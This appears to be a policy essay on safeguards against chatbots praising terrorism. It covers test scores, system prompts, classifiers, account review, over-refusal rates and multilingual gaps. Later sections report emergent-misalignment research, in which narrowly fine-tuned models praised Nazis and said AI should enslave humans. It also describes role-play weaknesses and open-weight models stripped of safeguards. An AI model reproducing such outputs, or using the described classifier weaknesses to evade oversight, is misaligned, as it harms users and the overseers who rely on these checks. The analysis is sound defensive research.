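OpenAI publishes a separate score for extremism, the share of answers that do not break its policy. Its *o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) gives o3 a perfect score on a standard test of extremist propaganda. On harder conversations drawn from real use, the same model scored 92.0 per cent, according to the *ChatGPT agent* card. The *GPT-5.6* card (2026) gives the August results for newer models. The table also includes two Anthropic models, for which Anthropic publishes only a combined figure.

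| Test | Model | Answers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard test of extremist propaganda (2025) | o3 | 100% |
| | o4-mini | 93% |
| OpenAI, difficult conversations about extremism (2025) | o3 | 92.0% |
| | ChatGPT agent | 98.9% |
| OpenAI, difficult conversations about extremism (August 2026) | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | 94.3% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.6% |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.5% |
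| OpenAI, extremist requests combining text and images (August 2026) | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | 98.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0% |
| Anthropic, harmful requests in 16 policy areas (2026) | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% |

OpenAI built the test around cases that earlier models had handled badly and ran it without the other safeguards, so GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 90.6 per cent does not mean that it endorses extremists in one conversation out of ten. The fall from the June model's 94.3 per cent was not statistically significant. The August scores on difficult conversations would all fit a test of 53 conversations in which each model failed three, four or five. If the test was that small, Sol failed only two more than the June model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, did at least as well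 as Sol in every category.

These scores do not show how often the models praised anyone, because praise for an attack and help with planning one both count as failures. They also do not distinguish a jihadist speech from a far-right joke. The separate tests that Czerwinsky and Macdonald want would make that distinction.

Anthropic's percentages are even less informative about the commander. They measure how often a response avoided helping with harm the user requested, and a user who only asks about an old bombing has not requested any harm.

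The written comments of Anthropic's reviewers are more useful. In tests on violent extremism, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 performed well on radicalisation and the legitimisation of violence. But on a few prompts, it was more willing than its predecessor to write persuasive material in the voice of a requested persona instead of stepping back to explain the subject. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 more often answered extremist claims with law or research, but that in several subject areas its failures were concentrated in requests framed as mock-ups, fiction or role-play. This weakness matters most here because a user who sets up the commander is asking for role-play.

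A model can also recognise a problem and carry on. Anthropic (2026) describes a test in which a simulated user asked Claude Opus 4.7 for creative writing that moved towards extremism. The model pointed out early where the conversation was heading, but it kept writing scenes that showed the emotional side of recruitment, with disclaimers and criticism worked into the story. A reader could take those scenes as a warning about recruitment or as a demonstration of it. The later Claude Mythos 5 continued to take earlier messages into account despite attempts to "start fresh" in the middle of a conversation about extremism.

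### Standing instructions

A provider can place written instructions, often called a system prompt, before every conversation. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 with and without the instructions it uses on claude.ai, its consumer website. With them, the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer fell from 3.35 to 0.80 per cent. The share of sensitive but legitimate requests that the model refused rose from 0.59 to 1.54 per cent. If users sent 100 such legitimate requests for every harmful one, the instructions would cause about 37 needless refusals for each harmful answer they prevented. That many refusals may be justified to prevent an answer that helps someone make a bomb, but not to prevent a sentence praising terrorism.

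The instructions also made Sonnet 5 less likely to write persuasive extremist text in a persona's voice. On a character site, however, the persona is usually part of the standing instructions. The site may tell the model never to promote terrorism, while the person who wrote the commander character tells it to be a proud militant, and the model has to reconcile the two.

Developers train models to put a provider's instructions above a user's. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99 per cent of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions. This training protects a site whose own instructions forbid the praise. It could make matters worse on a site that passes the description written by the persona's author to the model as if the site had written it, because the model would follow the persona more faithfully. Only a rule that ranks above the provider's instructions, like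 OpenAI's ban on praising violent extremists, would still apply.

### Classifiers on messages and replies

A classifier can check the user's message before the model answers, the reply before the user reads it, or both. It gives the text a score, and the provider sets the threshold for blocking the text or sending it for review. A lower threshold catches more praise of terrorism but also flags more harmless text, such as history essays.

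An input classifier would pass the user's question about the bombing, and should, because a historian could ask the same thing. The reply is harder to classify because a novelist's character and the commander may call the bombing heroic in exactly the same words. A classifier that reads only the reply cannot tell them apart. It also needs the persona's description and the earlier messages, which may show that one user is writing a chapter while another is talking to a man he admires. Even the full conversation will not distinguish the historian from the fifteen-year-old if both have typed the same messages to the same bot.

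A classifier can do better with reporting, because a good language model can recognise when a text attributes an opinion to someone else. It will make more mistakes with sarcasm, and with symbols whose meaning only a movement's followers know. Companies can warn each other about new symbols. In early 2026 the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, set up a group for exchanging such warnings, according to VOX-Pol.

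A company may have classifiers but not use them to detect praise of terrorism. Anthropic reports that the classifiers screening requests to Claude Fable 5 at its release covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work that could accelerate frontier AI development, a list that does not include violent extremism. Anthropic also monitors conversations in other ways, but its published test scores do not account for that monitoring. OpenAI added classifiers that analyse a model's internal activity as well as its text, but it describes them as a defence against cyber abuse.

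### Why most flags would be wrong

A classifier that makes few mistakes can still be wrong nearly every time it flags a conversation, if the thing it looks for is rare. The share of flags that are correct is called precision:

Precision = TPR·*p* / (TPR·*p* + FPR·(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of conversations in which the chatbot endorses terrorism. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of those that the classifier catches. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of innocent conversations that it flags.

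Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is one in 100,000, the classifier catches 95 per cent of endorsements, and it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everything else. The table shows the expected results for ten million conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot endorsed terrorism | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| The chatbot did not | About 10,000 | About 9,990,000 | 9,999,900 |

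Only 95 of about 10,095 flags are correct, or 0.94 per cent. To make half of the flags correct, the provider would have to reduce the false positive rate to about one in 105,000.

Real false positive rates may be much higher than 0.1 per cent on difficult subjects. SecureBio, an outside tester, tried GPT-6 Astra with its biology safeguards on. OpenAI reports that the system refused 82.9 per cent of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse and 4.7 per cent of harmless ones. A terrorism safeguard with those error rates would be right about once in 5,700 flags if endorsement were as rare as in the example. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because testers choose harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and most ordinary conversations are nothing like them.

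If the provider blocks every flagged reply, it interrupts only one innocent conversation in 1,000. Those errors would fall mostly on people discussing terrorism, because a request for a lasagne recipe will hardly ever trigger a terrorism classifier. If 20,000 of the ten million conversations concern terrorism and all of the roughly 10,000 mistakes fall among them, the provider blocks about half of the legitimate ones. A classifier with a low overall error rate could therefore make the chatbot nearly useless to a historian of terrorism.

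Human review would avoid many of these mistakes, but at five minutes per flag, reviewers would spend about 840 hours finding 95 endorsements, or almost nine hours for each one. They would also read the private conversations of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong.

A second classifier could help. If it had the same error rates as the first but made unrelated mistakes, about 90 per cent of the conversations that both flagged would be real endorsements. But both are likely to wrongly flag the same history essay. If the second classifier repeated half of the first one's mistakes, fewer than 2 per cent of the conversations that both flagged would be real endorsements.

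### Reviewing characters and accounts

A character site can improve these odds by counting flags for each character rather than judging each conversation alone. Suppose the commander praises the bombing in half of his conversations. With the same classifier, 20 of his conversations would produce nine or ten flags, while an ordinary character would produce about one flag in 1,000 conversations. Reviewers could then read the commander's description and a few replies, and decide whether to change or remove him.

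This seems the most promising way to find him, and it makes the site responsible rather than the people who talk to him. But a character designed to teach the history of terrorism would also collect many flags, so a person would still have to judge it. And a character with only one regular user might never collect enough flags for anyone to notice, even if that user is the fifteen-year-old.

Companies can also review accounts. The GPT-6 Astra card explains how OpenAI does this for biological, chemical and cyber misuse. The company looks for repeated attempts and signs that a user is moving towards something harmful. An account that reaches a risk threshold may get a more thorough automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, restrict what the model will do for it, or ban it.

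The same method suits a user who keeps asking how to repeat the bombing. It suits the commander's case less well, because the user's account contains only questions, while the description is in the author's account. If a character site buys access to another company's model, all its traffic may arrive under a single account, so the developer may be unable to tell the user and the author apart. OpenAI lets such customers attach an identifier for each end user so that it can act against one person without cutting off the whole site.

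OpenAI also uses a safeguard for violence and self-harm that combines warning signs from several conversations. It tested the safeguard on cases in which no single message revealed a harmful intention. This could help with the fifteen-year-old, whose admiration for the group might become clear only over many evenings. OpenAI can also apply stricter limits and encourage breaks if it predicts that a user is under 18. Its published tests for teenagers cover six subjects, including self-harm and emotional reliance, but not extremism.

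### Reports to the police

A mistaken report to the police can send officers to someone's home, which does far more damage than blocking a reply. Suppose human reviewers confirm 90 per cent of the 95 real endorsements and only 1 per cent of the 10,000 false flags. They would send the police about 186 reports, of which 100 would be wrong.

Even a correct report to the police would show only that a chatbot had praised terrorism, and the person it named might be a novelist. Under Hall's analysis of the closed loop, nobody has committed a terrorism offence, so officers would have little to investigate.

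A user's own messages are a much better reason for a report than the chatbot's praise of terrorism. If he names a target or asks how to obtain a weapon, the police may be able to prevent an attack. If a provider sent them thousands of reports about chatbots praising old bombings, they could miss a report about someone like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, about whom OpenAI never warned them.

### Refusing legitimate questions

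Developers measure over-refusal by sending a model requests that look suspicious but are acceptable. The 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reports that o3 complied with 84 per cent of the harmless requests in OpenAI's test, and o4-mini with 81 per cent.

More recent models refuse harmless requests much less often. In 2026, Anthropic rewrote harmless prompts to add elaborate justifications and academic framing, roughly as a graduate student might when asking about terrorist propaganda. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50 per cent of them and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 0.04 per cent. Anthropic reports that on its ordinary test, Claude Opus 5 refused 0.09 per cent of legitimate requests without standing instructions and 0.47 per cent on claude.ai.

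All these figures combine many subjects. The 0.47 per cent covers 16 policy areas, so the rate for questions about terrorism could be several times higher without changing the total much. There is some sign that refusals cluster by subject. Claude Sonnet 5 refused slightly more than its predecessor, mostly because it was cautious about explosives, including questions about safety procedures and regulation.

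*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested something closer to praise by asking six systems whether Nazism was evil and pressing them over several turns. Some of the simulated users were neutral, and others thought that history judged the Nazis too harshly. Of the 2,608 answers, two were refusals and none was rated favourable to Nazism. The sympathetic users got almost the same judgment as the neutral ones. Mistral was the least firm with the sympathetic users, sometimes attributing the judgment to "historical consensus" instead of giving it as its own.

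So current models can discuss an extremist movement without refusing or flattering the user. But Nazism is an easy case, because almost every source a model learns from condemns it. A harder test would be to ask about an armed independence movement with living supporters, or to ask the model to play one of its members.

### Other languages

Anthropic runs its tests of single requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, but reports only one average for all seven. Claude Sonnet 5's score of 96.65 per cent on harmful requests could mean that it did equally well in every language or, if the languages had equal weight, that it scored 99 per cent in six and less than 83 per cent in the seventh. These tests do not include Basque, the language of many of ETA's supporters, or Hausa, which is widely spoken where Boko Haram operates.

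Translation makes praise harder to detect. The Arabic word *shaheed* is often translated as "martyr", but people also use it for victims of crime and accidents. In 2024 Meta's Oversight Board advised the company to stop removing posts merely because they applied the word to someone on its list of dangerous people. A chatbot classifier that treated the word as praise would block Arabic news reports and condolences, while one that ignored it would miss some tributes to bombers.

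### When unrelated training leads a model to praise Nazis

Further training can damage a model's safeguards even when the new material has nothing to do with extremism. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws and did not warn the user. When they then asked it a selected set of questions on other subjects, about a fifth of its answers were what they called misaligned, such as the claim that AI should enslave humans. When they asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, its answers sometimes named Nazi leaders and praised them.

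Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The one-fifth figure covers every kind of misaligned answer, so the rate of praise for Nazis was lower. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The flawed code was the same, so the model must have learned from the apparent purpose of the answers as well as their content.

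Other researchers reproduced the effect with different material in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). Training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty while it wrote reduced the rate only to between 21 and 24 per cent.

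Better early training does not seem to prevent the problem. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models trained on different mixtures of text about AI, one of which included extra material about well-behaved systems. The researchers then trained each model on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or advice about extreme sports. All four became misaligned after each kind of training, even those that had behaved much better beforehand.

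Researchers have proposed different explanations. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that became stronger in the misaligned models, and they linked it to morally questionable characters. On this account, the bad examples teach the model to play a kind of villain, and it stays in that role when it answers questions about other subjects, such as history. A few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues argue that it is easier to train a model to be bad in general than to be bad in only one area. The two ideas are compatible, since a general villain may be the easiest thing for the model to learn.

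*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still treats the cause as an open question. It notes that the effect appears across model families and sizes, but that the measured rate changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. Some measurements also don't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The 40.7 per cent rate for Llama is therefore better evidence that the effect is large than of its exact size.

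The practical lesson for a character site is to test for extremism after any further training, even on finance or medicine, because the model could start praising extremists even when no persona calls for it. However, the experiments used deliberately bad advice, so they give little reason to expect the same result from training on sound customer-service answers. A classifier that checks replies would still help, because detecting the praise does not depend on knowing why the model produced it.

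### Models outside the developer's control

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In Tech Against Terrorism's July pilot, two altered models complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests, most of which sought practical help rather than praise. Falcon3, an unaltered open-weight model, ranked among the safest, so publishing a model's weights did not by itself make it unsafe.

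Tech Against Terrorism wants to focus on how people distribute and test open-weight models, for example by tracking altered versions, rather than ban them. This might make such models harder to find but would not affect copies people already have. Account reviews and police reports depend on a company that can see the conversation, so if someone runs the commander on his own computer, the only safeguards are the ones he decides to keep.
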